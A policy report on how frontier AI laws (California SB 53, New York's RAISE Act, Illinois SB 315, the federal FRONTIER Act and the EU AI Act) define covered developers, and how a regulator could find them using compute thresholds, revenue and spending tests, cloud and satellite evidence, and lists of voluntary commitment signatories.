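# Identifying which developers and data centers a frontier AI regulator would cover

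## What a frontier AI regulator needs to know and where it can learn it

Frontier AI regulation places special duties on companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These laws are new, and the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, counts them in only three US states and the European Union. A bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives would add a federal definition. California's law, signed in September 2025, is a fair example of what such statutes require. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, a large developer must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within fifteen days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

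All of this requires the state to know which developers and data centers it is regulating. It needs a legal person to fine and a street address to inspect. Incident reporting is harder still, because an office that receives no report cannot tell whether a company has had no incidents or has never regarded itself as covered. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of technical monitoring methods, states more generally that without visibility into how companies use computing power, nobody can verify or enforce the thresholds and reporting duties based on it.

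A complete list of developers and data centers also won't emerge on its own. A company can buy or rent chips, run them for some months and release a model without disclosing how much computation it used, or keep the model in-house and disclose nothing. Data centers generate more records, but these are scattered among the local authorities that issue their air, water and building permits in the US. What those authorities publish varies from place to place, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how that nonprofit research institute tracks such sites. The federal government has only begun to count data centers. In March 2026 the US Energy Information Administration launched voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. It had identified 196 companies operating data centers across the three areas (EIA 2026). Its plan for a first mandatory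 survey followed in April, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026). The surveys are meant to measure energy use, which does not by itself show who is training which models.

So even informed observers can disagree about which developers have crossed a compute threshold. Brookings wrote that no current model met California's threshold of 10^26 operations and that the figure was several orders of magnitude above current practice. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had already passed it in February 2025. Epoch's estimate is better supported because it is based on the hardware and training time that xAI and Musk described.

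### Counting the arithmetic

The laws pick out developers mainly by the amount of arithmetic used to build a model. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. An Nvidia H100, the AI chip that analysts use as a yardstick, can perform about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. According to Epoch AI, if everyone on Earth did one calculation every second, training a frontier model would take about 400 million years. With eight billion people and 31.5 million seconds in a year, that is roughly 10^26 operations, which is also the threshold in several US laws.

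Regulators like compute as a measure for practical reasons. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that compute is relatively easy to define, measure and verify, and that a high threshold automatically spares small developers because training at that level is so expensive. CSET also doubts that compute will suffice alone in the longer term. Compute also helps a regulator identify developers and data centers, because using large amounts of it requires chips, electricity and money, which other people can notice.

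During a training run, chips repeatedly adjust a model's parameters, its internal numbers, in response to data. The largest publicly known run produced Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. It also estimates that the run took 246 million hours of H100 time, which would be a little over three months on 100,000 chips. Developers use many times as much computation on experiments and abandoned models as on the final run.

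A run uses a computing cluster, a set of AI chips networked closely enough to work on it together. The largest data centers draw about a gigawatt, enough for around a million US homes according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch AI counts a group of nearby buildings, usually less than 10 km apart, as one data center if they run AI hardware and share a hardware owner or an operator, even if no network connects them. One data center can therefore hold several clusters, and a developer can spread one run over several data centers.

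Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed, the fraction of that speed they achieve, and the number of seconds they run. If the chips achieve one third of their peak speed, a cluster of 100,000 H100s reaches the threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about two and a half weeks. SpaceXAI (the current name of xAI) owns the largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At the same efficiency, a run using the whole site would reach the threshold in little more than a day. A regulator that first hears of a run when it passes the threshold may have no time to act.

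### Who does what

Several companies usually have a hand in a frontier model, and only one of them is the developer.

| Role | What the company does | What it can know about a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Designs the model and directs its training | The planned and actual compute, the purpose, the test results |
| Data center operator | Runs the building and the machines | The power drawn, the equipment installed, the tenant |
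| Cloud provider | Rents out computing power | The customer's account and the chip-hours billed |
| Chip seller | Sells the processors | The buyer and the quantity, though often not the eventual user |
| Adapter | Modifies a finished model or builds a product on it | Its own changes, and little about the original training |

Frontier laws put their main duties on the developer. The operator, the cloud provider and the chip seller matter to a regulator mainly as sources of evidence. The adapter is easy to mistake for a developer because its name is often on the product. EU law separates the two by distinguishing a model from a system. The European Commission explains that a model becomes an AI system only once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A firm that adds a chat window to another company's model has therefore built a system without training a model. Extensive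 retraining blurs the boundary, so the legal definitions have to specify how much retraining makes an adapter a developer.

One company can also hold several of these roles. Google designs AI chips, owns data centers, rents them to customers and trains its own models. SpaceX trains Grok and now rents computing capacity to two competitors, Anthropic and Google. A regulator therefore can't reliably identify the developer by looking up who owns the hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading developers were using the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for nearly half of that and own very little of the hardware they use.

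Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rents computing capacity from several companies. Its stock-market prospectus of October 2026 names Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its main cloud suppliers and discloses further deals with SpaceX, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Anthropic is also setting up what it calls its own data centers, but outside partners will secure the land and power, manage the sites and lease the computing capacity to Anthropic. In *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, Anthropic states that it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. Some of the rented capacity may be used only to serve customers and not for training. The SpaceX deal covered an entire data center with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and Anthropic presented it as a way to raise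 limits for subscribers. Anthropic has also built software that allocates its work across the different providers' chips. An inspector who wanted to see a Claude model in training would first have to find out which provider's site to visit.

### How a government learns a name

A regulator can learn most directly from the companies themselves. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early and detailed proposal, listed registration and reporting among three building blocks that any such regime would need. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says a government would want notice before a frontier training run, details of physical security and cybersecurity, reports of large data centers and large foreign cloud jobs, and safety test results. The paper argues that the burden should be light because only a few companies can carry out such runs, and they do so once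 or twice a year.

Declaration is also the only reliable way to learn a run's planned total before it begins, because until then the figure exists only in the developer's own documents. For declaration to work, the company must be able to tell in advance whether it meets the definition, the law must require it to declare, and it must be worse off if it stays silent. The 2025 paper would secure the last condition by authorizing only developers who submit to oversight to train potentially risky frontier systems. Where the sanction is a fine, the regulator must find the silent company some other way before it can impose one.

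A regulator may be able to get information from third parties. Cloud providers keep billing records, chip sellers keep order records, and employees know what their employer is training (California's law protects those who report safety concerns from retaliation). Reporting by hardware owners is attractive because ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so reports from five companies could in principle describe most of it. But the owners use part of that capacity for their own models. When Google DeepMind trains in Google's data centers, the developer and the hardware owner are the same company, so a report from Google amounts to a declaration by the developer.

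Someone also has to combine the reports that third parties submit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that cloud providers already hold data covering the core indicators a monitor would want, but that each provider sees only its own customers and none sees computing done on a company's own premises. If a developer splits its work equally among four providers, each sees only a quarter of the total. The regulator may therefore miss a frontier developer unless it can match the accounts to one customer, which is the purpose of customer identification. The providers also need a legal duty, or at least permission, to share information their customers consider confidential.

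Anyone can monitor AI development from outside without the company's cooperation, but only where there is visible evidence. Satellites can detect large data centers because the cooling equipment is too big to hide. Epoch AI combines satellite images with permits, news and company statements, and it estimated on December 3, 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's installed AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. Even when a data center has been measured perfectly, outsiders may not be able to tell which developer uses it, since rental arrangements are often secret. Outsiders can also estimate a released model's training compute from its benchmark scores and technical reports, but they may have no such evidence for a model that its developer uses only internally.

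These sources are most useful together. A satellite image can show that a large site exists, the cloud provider can identify its tenant, and the tenant can explain what it is training. A regulator that has only declarations cannot verify them. Satellite images alone will mostly help it identify the owners of data centers, who may not be the developers training models there.

### Two ways to get the list wrong

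A regulator's list of covered developers can omit a developer that belongs on it or include one that does not. The Center for Data Innovation describes a similar trade-off in drafting definitions, where categories that are too broad burden relatively benign models and categories that are too narrow miss risky ones. But even with a perfect definition, a regulator can make both errors if it has the facts wrong.

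In an outside search using data up to mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models that it estimated had used at least 10^25 FLOP, the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. It found another 22 that it believed fell below the threshold but could not rule out. An official relying on this search would have had to choose between listing only the 33, which might omit as many as 22 models that belonged, and listing all 55, which might include as many as 22 that did not. The real uncertainty was wider, because some of the 33 estimates were speculative.

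A developer left off the regulator's list publishes no safety plan and reports no incidents, and it avoids expenses that its listed competitors bear. The government also understands the industry less well, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that giving policymakers and the public a better understanding of frontier risks is arguably the main task of such regulation for now. Even one omission matters, because Brookings estimated that California's law covers roughly five to eight companies, so a single missing company could be an eighth of the list or more.

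A company wrongly included on the list has to spend money on lawyers and staff time, and its case takes up the attention of an office that may have little to spare. This error tends to come to light because the company has good reason to object, while a wrongly omitted developer has no such reason to come forward. Few complaints are therefore some evidence that wrong inclusions are rare, but almost no evidence about omissions. Because there are so few candidates, it seems sensible to send a letter of inquiry in doubtful cases, which takes little effort on either side, and to impose the full duties only on companies that are clearly covered.

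Omissions also arise over time as developers train larger models. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a developer whose largest model used 10^25 FLOP would pass 10^26 about seventeen months later. Epoch AI extrapolated from earlier growth and projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

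## Deciding which developers the law covers

California, New York and Illinois use two steps to define which companies they regulate. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or begins to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. If it also passes a size test, it becomes a large frontier developer, and the heavier duties, such as writing a safety plan, apply to this smaller group. A federal bill would keep the compute threshold but base the size test partly on spending. The European Union has no size test, so coverage there depends only on the model.

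The size test affects which developers appear on an official list. New York, Illinois and the federal bill require only large frontier developers to file a statement with the government, so a smaller company can meet the legal definition of a frontier developer without appearing on any agency's list.

### The five definitions

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) came first and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, rewritten in March 2026, now matches California's definitions almost word for word. Illinois followed in July with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers,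 as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports. The federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). In the EU AI Act, the relevant definitions are in Articles 3 and 51.

| Law | Compute line | Size test | Affiliates | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | When coverage begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year | Their revenue counts | Count toward the line | January 1, 2026; for each developer, at the start of training |
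| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year | Their revenue counts | Count toward the line | January 1, 2027; for each developer, at the start of training |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year | Their revenue counts | Count toward the line | January 1, 2027, with safety plans and audits from 2028; for each developer, at the start of training |
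| FRONTIER Act (bill) | More than 10^26 operations | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months; a higher tier at $5 billion and $10 billion | Their revenue and spending count | Count toward the line | For large developers, one year after enactment or 90 days after qualifying, whichever is later |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption of systemic risk | None | No role in the definition | Count, under the Commission's guidelines | August 2, 2025 for new models; August 2, 2027 for older ones |

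Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on narrower data. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model toward the better ones. Both can now take up a large share of a model's total compute, so a law that counted only the original training run would miss much of that compute.

All four American texts apply only to a "foundation model", which must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A specialized model for predicting protein structures would not be covered, however much compute its training used. The four texts also count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer can't avoid coverage by training in integer arithmetic. The EU threshold mentions only floating-point operations.

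Small differences in wording can affect whether a law covers a developer that has only just begun a training run. California and New York cover a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power. Illinois and the federal bill don't mention intent. They cover anyone who initiates the training of a frontier model, but they define such a model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A developer three weeks into a three-month run could argue that no frontier model exists yet. A court would probably reject this argument, since accepting it would make the words about initiating training meaningless. California's wording avoids the dispute, although outsiders will find it hard to establish what a company intends.

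The state laws add a developer's revenue to that of its affiliates, meaning anyone who controls it, anyone it controls, and anyone under the same control. A lab with no sales therefore counts as large if its parent company earns more than $500 million. A minority investor's revenue doesn't count unless its stake amounts to control, which New York and Illinois do not define. This could matter a good deal because technology companies have put billions of dollars into AI developers they do not own outright.

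The federal bill's definition of "affiliate" may contain a drafting error. The text, dated the day before introduction, covers an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", is controlled by it that way, or shares a controller with it that way. Read literally, this excludes a parent that owns its lab directly. The sponsors probably didn't intend that, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes both size tests as including affiliates and mentions no such limit.

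The laws also differ in their territorial reach. New York's applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It exempts Empire AI, a research consortium in the state, and accredited New York colleges when they do academic research on AI. New York and Illinois both define a "person" to include individuals, companies and nongovernmental organizations, which appears to leave out a government laboratory that trains its own model.

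### The federal bill's tiers

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers. Anyone in interstate or foreign commerce who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, whatever their size. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, has both taken in more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development during the preceding 36 months. A very large frontier developer has both taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period, and it must submit to continuing assessment by a government-licensed verifier.

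These thresholds are three-year totals. On a yearly average, the large tier begins at about $17 million in revenue, a thirtieth of the states' $500 million threshold, and about $333 million in AI spending. The very large tier begins at about $1.7 billion in revenue and $3.3 billion in AI spending. Because the large tier's revenue threshold is so low, it includes companies that have raised a lot of money but sold little.

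The bill counts money spent on developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, however the company treats it in its accounts. It doesn't mention the cost of running finished models for customers. A company that uses the same chips for training and for serving customers would have to divide the expense between the two, and the regulator would have to trust the division or audit it. The spending doesn't have to be on frontier models, so a carmaker's work on self-driving software would count toward the $1 billion. But the law would cover the carmaker only if it also trained a foundation model above the compute threshold.

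The federal test also classifies a growing developer as large sooner. It looks back from the first day of each month, while the states use the previous calendar year. Suppose a developer with a frontier model earns $100 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027. The states would not treat it as large until January 1, 2028. The federal test would treat it as large at some point in 2026, if it had spent $1 billion on AI by then. Because the federal window is long, a company in decline stays in its tier until its old spending drops out of the calculation.

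The bill is still a proposal. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026 with four cosponsors, two from each party. Obernolte's office presented it as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. In August, cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee markup in September and for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). In early September the bill was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*). Around then, members of both parties were floating other AI proposals ahead of the midterm elections (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress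 ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill would also affect the state definitions, because it would bar states from imposing new obligations on frontier developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets. If the bill passed in this form, the federal tiers could become the only American definition that matters for a list of covered developers.

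### Four invented developers

Four imaginary companies show how far the five laws can disagree.

- **The established lab** trained its latest model with 5 × 10^26 operations and sells it worldwide. It earns $30 billion a year and has spent $40 billion on AI development in the past 36 months.
- **The start-up** works entirely in California and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which it uses internally and has not released. Investors have funded $3 billion of AI spending over 36 months. Research contracts brought in $60 million over that time, $30 million of it last year.
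- **The foreign lab** trained a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and put the weights online for anyone to download, including in New York and the EU. It has little revenue, but its parent group earns $2 billion a year. Together they have spent $700 million on AI in 36 months.
- **The modifier** downloaded the foreign lab's model and retrained it with a further 6 × 10^25 operations. It sells the result in the US and the EU. It earns $900 million a year and has spent $400 million on AI in 36 months.

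| Developer | California | New York | Illinois | FRONTIER Act | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established lab | Large | Large | Large | Very large | Covered |
| Start-up | Frontier developer, not large | Outside the law's scope | Frontier developer, not large | Large | Not yet |
| Foreign lab | Large | Large | Large | Frontier developer, lowest tier | Covered |
| Modifier | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear; large if covered | Unclear; lowest tier if covered | Covered |

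Only the established lab is classified consistently. The start-up has spent billions of dollars on AI, yet no state counts it as large, and New York's law doesn't cover it at all as long as its model stays out of the state. The federal bill would put it in the large tier because its $60 million in revenue is just above the threshold. With $45 million in revenue and the same models and spending, it would fall to the lowest tier. EU duties apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, which the start-up hasn't done. If it plans to, it has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its training run will pass 10^25 FLOP.

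The foreign lab is in the opposite position. Its parent's revenue makes it large in all three states, but its modest AI spending keeps it in the lowest federal tier. Releasing its weights openly doesn't exempt it. The New York State Legislature defines deployment as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which describes a public download well. The EU relaxes some duties for open-source models but withdraws most of that relief from models with systemic risk. Even where the law covers the lab, a fine may be hard to collect if the company has no American office.

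The company that modifies an existing model is the hardest to classify. Its finished model took 2.1 × 10^26 operations, including the original run, and all four American texts count the original run and later modifications together when determining whether a model is a frontier model. In California and New York, coverage then also depends on how much computing power the company itself has used, which is only 6 × 10^25 operations. Under the Illinois text and the federal bill, it depends on whether the company trained a frontier model with computing power that meets the definition. A regulator could say it did, because the definition includes the original run. The company could answer that the definition refers to modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", which suggests that the same developer carries out both stages.

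The EU has a clearer rule. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Here the modifier used 40%, so it would count as a provider. If it couldn't determine or estimate the original compute, the threshold would be a third of 10^25 FLOP, which it would also have exceeded. An American regulator could borrow this approach. A fixed fraction gives the modifier a number to check before it starts, but someone has to disclose or estimate the original compute.

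### The case for a compute line, and its weaknesses

CSET's practical case for compute has held up fairly well, partly because developers can calculate the figure from their own plans. A common rule of thumb for language models is to multiply the parameters active at each step by the tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with one trillion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so its developer would know before buying any chip time that the model would pass the American threshold. Tests of dangerous capabilities can't give this notice because they can only be run once a model exists.

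A company can be less certain in advance whether the law will cover it when later training counts toward the total. Suppose a company plans a training run of 8 × 10^25 operations and finishes it. Six months later, its researchers find that reinforcement learning works unusually well on the model, and they add another 3 × 10^25. The total is now 1.1 × 10^26, which makes the company a frontier developer. The decision to add training may have looked routine to the team that made it, and the company's lawyers may hear of it late. A company near the threshold therefore needs to keep a running total of the operations used to train each model.

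The regulator also needs to know which compute to count toward a model's total. Developers often use one model to write training data for another, or train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation. The American definitions mention the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other modifications, but not the compute that a separate model uses to produce the data. The European Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate synthetic data. The same small model could therefore have quite different totals under the American and EU rules.

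A deeper problem is that the laws are meant to address what a model can do, but compute measures only how much computation went into training it. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations today would take 7.5 × 10^25 in two years. Its developer would fall outside every American definition, even though the model would be just as dangerous as one covered today. This problem grows each year, and it makes the laws more likely to miss developers that train efficiently and spend less, whom a regulator is already less likely to know about.

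Developers can also improve results after training by letting a model reason for longer on each problem or by running many copies together. None of this computation counts toward a training compute threshold. The threshold would treat two companies with identical models alike, even if one could afford to run 100,000 copies and so do far more with them. This is a strong objection to using training compute as the only measure of risk. It is a weaker objection to using training compute to identify which companies to cover, because those with enough chips to run frontier models on that scale have usually trained large models too.

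A sharp threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. The American laws count each model's compute separately, so a company could train ten models with 9 × 10^25 operations each, nine times the threshold in total, and never become a frontier developer. The temptation is probably small for a leading company. Epoch AI's cost estimate for Grok 4 implies that a run at 10^26 operations costs about $100 million if costs rise in proportion to compute, and a company prepared to spend that much is unlikely to accept a weaker model to avoid paperwork. A smaller company already planning a run near the threshold has less to lose by scaling it back. If the regulator could see models below the threshold, a cluster just under it would be a useful warning that companies may be avoiding the law.

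### Defining the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the large companies at the frontier instead of models above a compute line. A law could identify these companies by their total spending on AI research and development. They argue partly that training compute has become a poorer guide since developers learned to get better results from reasoning at the time of use. They also point out that many of the risks lie in how a company behaves as a whole, rather than in a single finished model. A developer's security against theft, its internal use of unreleased models and its handling of research discoveries all affect public safety.

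The proposal has clear advantages for anyone compiling a list. There are fewer companies than models, and they last longer. Once a regulator lists a company, it doesn't have to decide whether each new version of a model crosses a threshold, and the company can't get off the list by splitting its work among several smaller models. A spending threshold also counts experiments and abandoned runs, which a compute threshold for a single model leaves out. A company's budget will usually show that it is entering the field well before it finishes a frontier model.

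One objection to a spending test is that a small company might build a dangerous model cheaply, and the test would miss it by design. Defenders can reply that a compute line would miss it too if the company succeeded through efficiency. If many small companies could do the same, regulating a short list of developers would no longer work well under either definition. This reply is convincing for a future in which dangerous models take little money and little compute. It is less convincing for a company like the imaginary foreign lab, which passed 10^26 operations with group spending of only $700 million, because a compute line would cover that company and a $1 billion spending test would not.

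A spending test could also cover too many companies. Large firms spend heavily on recommendation systems, advertising and robotics, so a pure spending test would include some that train nothing near the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach can address this by narrowing the kind of spending that counts, but officials would then have to sort research budgets into categories, and companies will disagree with them about how to count shared staff and chips. Private companies don't have to publish their accounts, so outsiders would have even less to check than they do with compute.

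The American laws already combine the two approaches, using the model to decide which developers are covered and the company's finances to decide which of them bear the heavier duties. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach because it also tests AI spending. But it counts a developer as large only if it passes all three tests, on compute, revenue and spending, and each added test can only shorten the list. The law doesn't cover a company that spends $10 billion on AI but has no model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or an efficient developer that trained a highly capable model with less compute than that.

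To find companies it might be missing, a regulator would do better to question any company that passes either the compute test or the spending test. Full duties could still depend on passing both. The spending test would catch companies that are preparing for a frontier run and those that have stopped just below the compute threshold. Congress could add this broader questioning to the bill without changing its tiers.

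### Who can move the lines

Any fixed threshold will go out of date, and the laws give different bodies the power to change it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years. The bill tells this official to set them so that they cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. But the official may only raise them. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, because they make the same capability available for fewer operations, and the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress for a new law to lower it. The sponsors may have wanted to reassure small developers that no official could later extend the law to them. The restriction also means that efficient developers could fall outside the law over time, and nobody in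 the executive branch could correct this.

The EU's threshold has the opposite problem, because it will cover more and more developers who don't fit the law's own definition as the leading models grow. Article 51 assigns systemic risk to models with "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that it has them. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used fifty times that amount, so a new model at the threshold is likely to be far from the most advanced. The same estimate implies that a training run at 10^25 FLOP costs about $10 million, which many companies that aren't frontier developers could afford.

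The Commission can raise or lower the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, to keep up with technical change. Raising it to 10^26 would match the American laws and spare smaller companies, but it would also release every developer whose largest model falls between the old and new thresholds. Some of those models will be more capable than models trained with the same amount of compute were when the EU chose its threshold. The Commission has less need to change the threshold quickly than an American regulator would, because a provider above it can already argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. The Commission could therefore raise the threshold and still cover an unusually capable smaller model, but it would first have to learn that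 the model exists.

California leaves the decision to its legislature but requires regular advice. The California Department of Technology must assess the three definitions every year and recommend any changes, with the first report due by January 1, 2027. It collected public comments until June 2026. The statute tells the department to consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, and to align with a federal definition where that fits the law's purposes. It must also take into account input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government. The other three criteria concern how the definition would work in practice:

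- whether a developer can tell, before it begins to train or deploy a model, that the law will cover it, with earlier answers preferred
- how complicated it is to determine whether the law covers a person or a model, with simpler tests preferred
- whether someone other than the developer can verify the answer

These are good criteria for a list, but no existing test meets all of them. A planned compute total gives the earliest answer, but outsiders can only estimate it, and later reinforcement learning may change it. Revenue is simple, and listed companies publish audited figures. A developer knows on January 1 whether it met the revenue test for the previous year. AI spending is harder to define, and outsiders can see almost none of it at a private company. Measured capability would track the risk most closely, but a developer couldn't be certain before training whether the law would cover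 it.

The statute also states a purpose for each definition, and the one for large frontier developers is to reach those that are "well-resourced". Revenue is a poor measure of a developer's resources. The imaginary start-up has $3 billion to spend on AI and counts as small in California, while the foreign lab spends less than a quarter as much and counts as large. The department could fix this by recommending that a developer qualify through either revenue or AI spending, though this test would be more complicated and harder for outsiders to verify. To limit these drawbacks, it could let officials use money raised from investors, which start-ups often announce, as a first indication of spending and ask for accounts only when the amount is near the threshold.

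## Starting from companies that signed voluntary commitments

Once a law has defined a frontier developer, the regulator needs to know which companies to ask. The quickest way is to start with those that have signed voluntary safety commitments, because governments and industry bodies have published their names and usually have a contact at each company. Six lists begun between 2023 and 2026 name 53 companies in all. Most of these companies aren't known to have trained a model using anywhere near 10^26 operations, and a few well-known developers aren't on any of the lists.

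### Two early pledges

In July 2023 the Biden White House persuaded seven companies to make voluntary safety commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September and Apple the following July, bringing the total to 16. They promised to test models before release, to share information about managing risks with the government, and to report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. They did not promise to disclose training compute. Promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could sign without ever building a model they covered. Adobe, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI all signed, though none was a leading developer of general-purpose models.

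The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 attracted more foreign companies. The British and South Korean governments secured 16 signatories for their AI summit in Seoul, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would assess their models' risks and when they would hold a model back (MLex, 2025). *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organizers had approached several Chinese companies, but only Zhipu signed at first. In February 2025 the British government added 01.AI and MiniMax from China and Magic and Nvidia from the United States, for a total of 20.

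Both lists are now useful mainly as historical records. Inflection is on both, but Microsoft had hired away its chief executive and most of its staff two months before the Seoul summit.

### The lists now in use

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Any current or "potential future provider" of a general-purpose model can sign, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. To do so, a company submits a form signed by someone with the authority to bind it, such as a senior executive. Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories in August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, plus xAI, which signed only one of the three chapters.

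xAI accepted the chapter on safety and security and left out those on transparency and copyright. The transparency chapter contains a standard form for documenting a model, with a field for the compute used in training, and the Commission's AI Office can ask to see it. None of the other five lists comes with anything similar. So the developer of Grok 4, the largest publicly known run, has opted out of the part most useful for applying a compute threshold. It still has to meet the Act's transparency duties by other means.

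A company that signed the safety chapter doesn't necessarily train one of the most advanced models, because the European Commission lets smaller providers sign it too. A company missing from the Commission's list may still have signed, because the Commission publishes only the names of those that agree to be listed. Signatories can also withdraw at any time. Accexible was on the list in April 2026 but was gone by September. It may have withdrawn or chosen not to be named, or the Commission may have corrected the list.

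The AI Office knows more about providers than it publishes. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed, and the office has been receiving information from providers and holding technical talks with them since August 2025. To say "most", officials must have some idea of who all the relevant providers are. Their working list, including providers that haven't signed, would be more useful to another regulator than the public list of signatories.

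The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests frontier models under agreements with individual developers. CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, MeriTalk reports. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed.

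When a developer gives CAISI an unreleased model, the government learns that the model exists, which outsiders may have no way of knowing. CAISI does not necessarily learn how much compute the developer used to train it, since evaluators can measure what a model does without knowing how it was trained.

In June 2026 the Trump administration was pressing Meta to accept federal review as well. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Meta as the lone holdout among major US developers. But Amazon, which also trains its own models, was not among the five companies CAISI had named, so the description depends on which developers count as major. A newer federal framework for testing whether models can carry out cyberattacks is also voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

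The UK government obtained its first promises of access at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, where eight companies agreed to "deepen" access to their models before release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The table below omits this pledge because all eight companies later signed the Seoul commitments.

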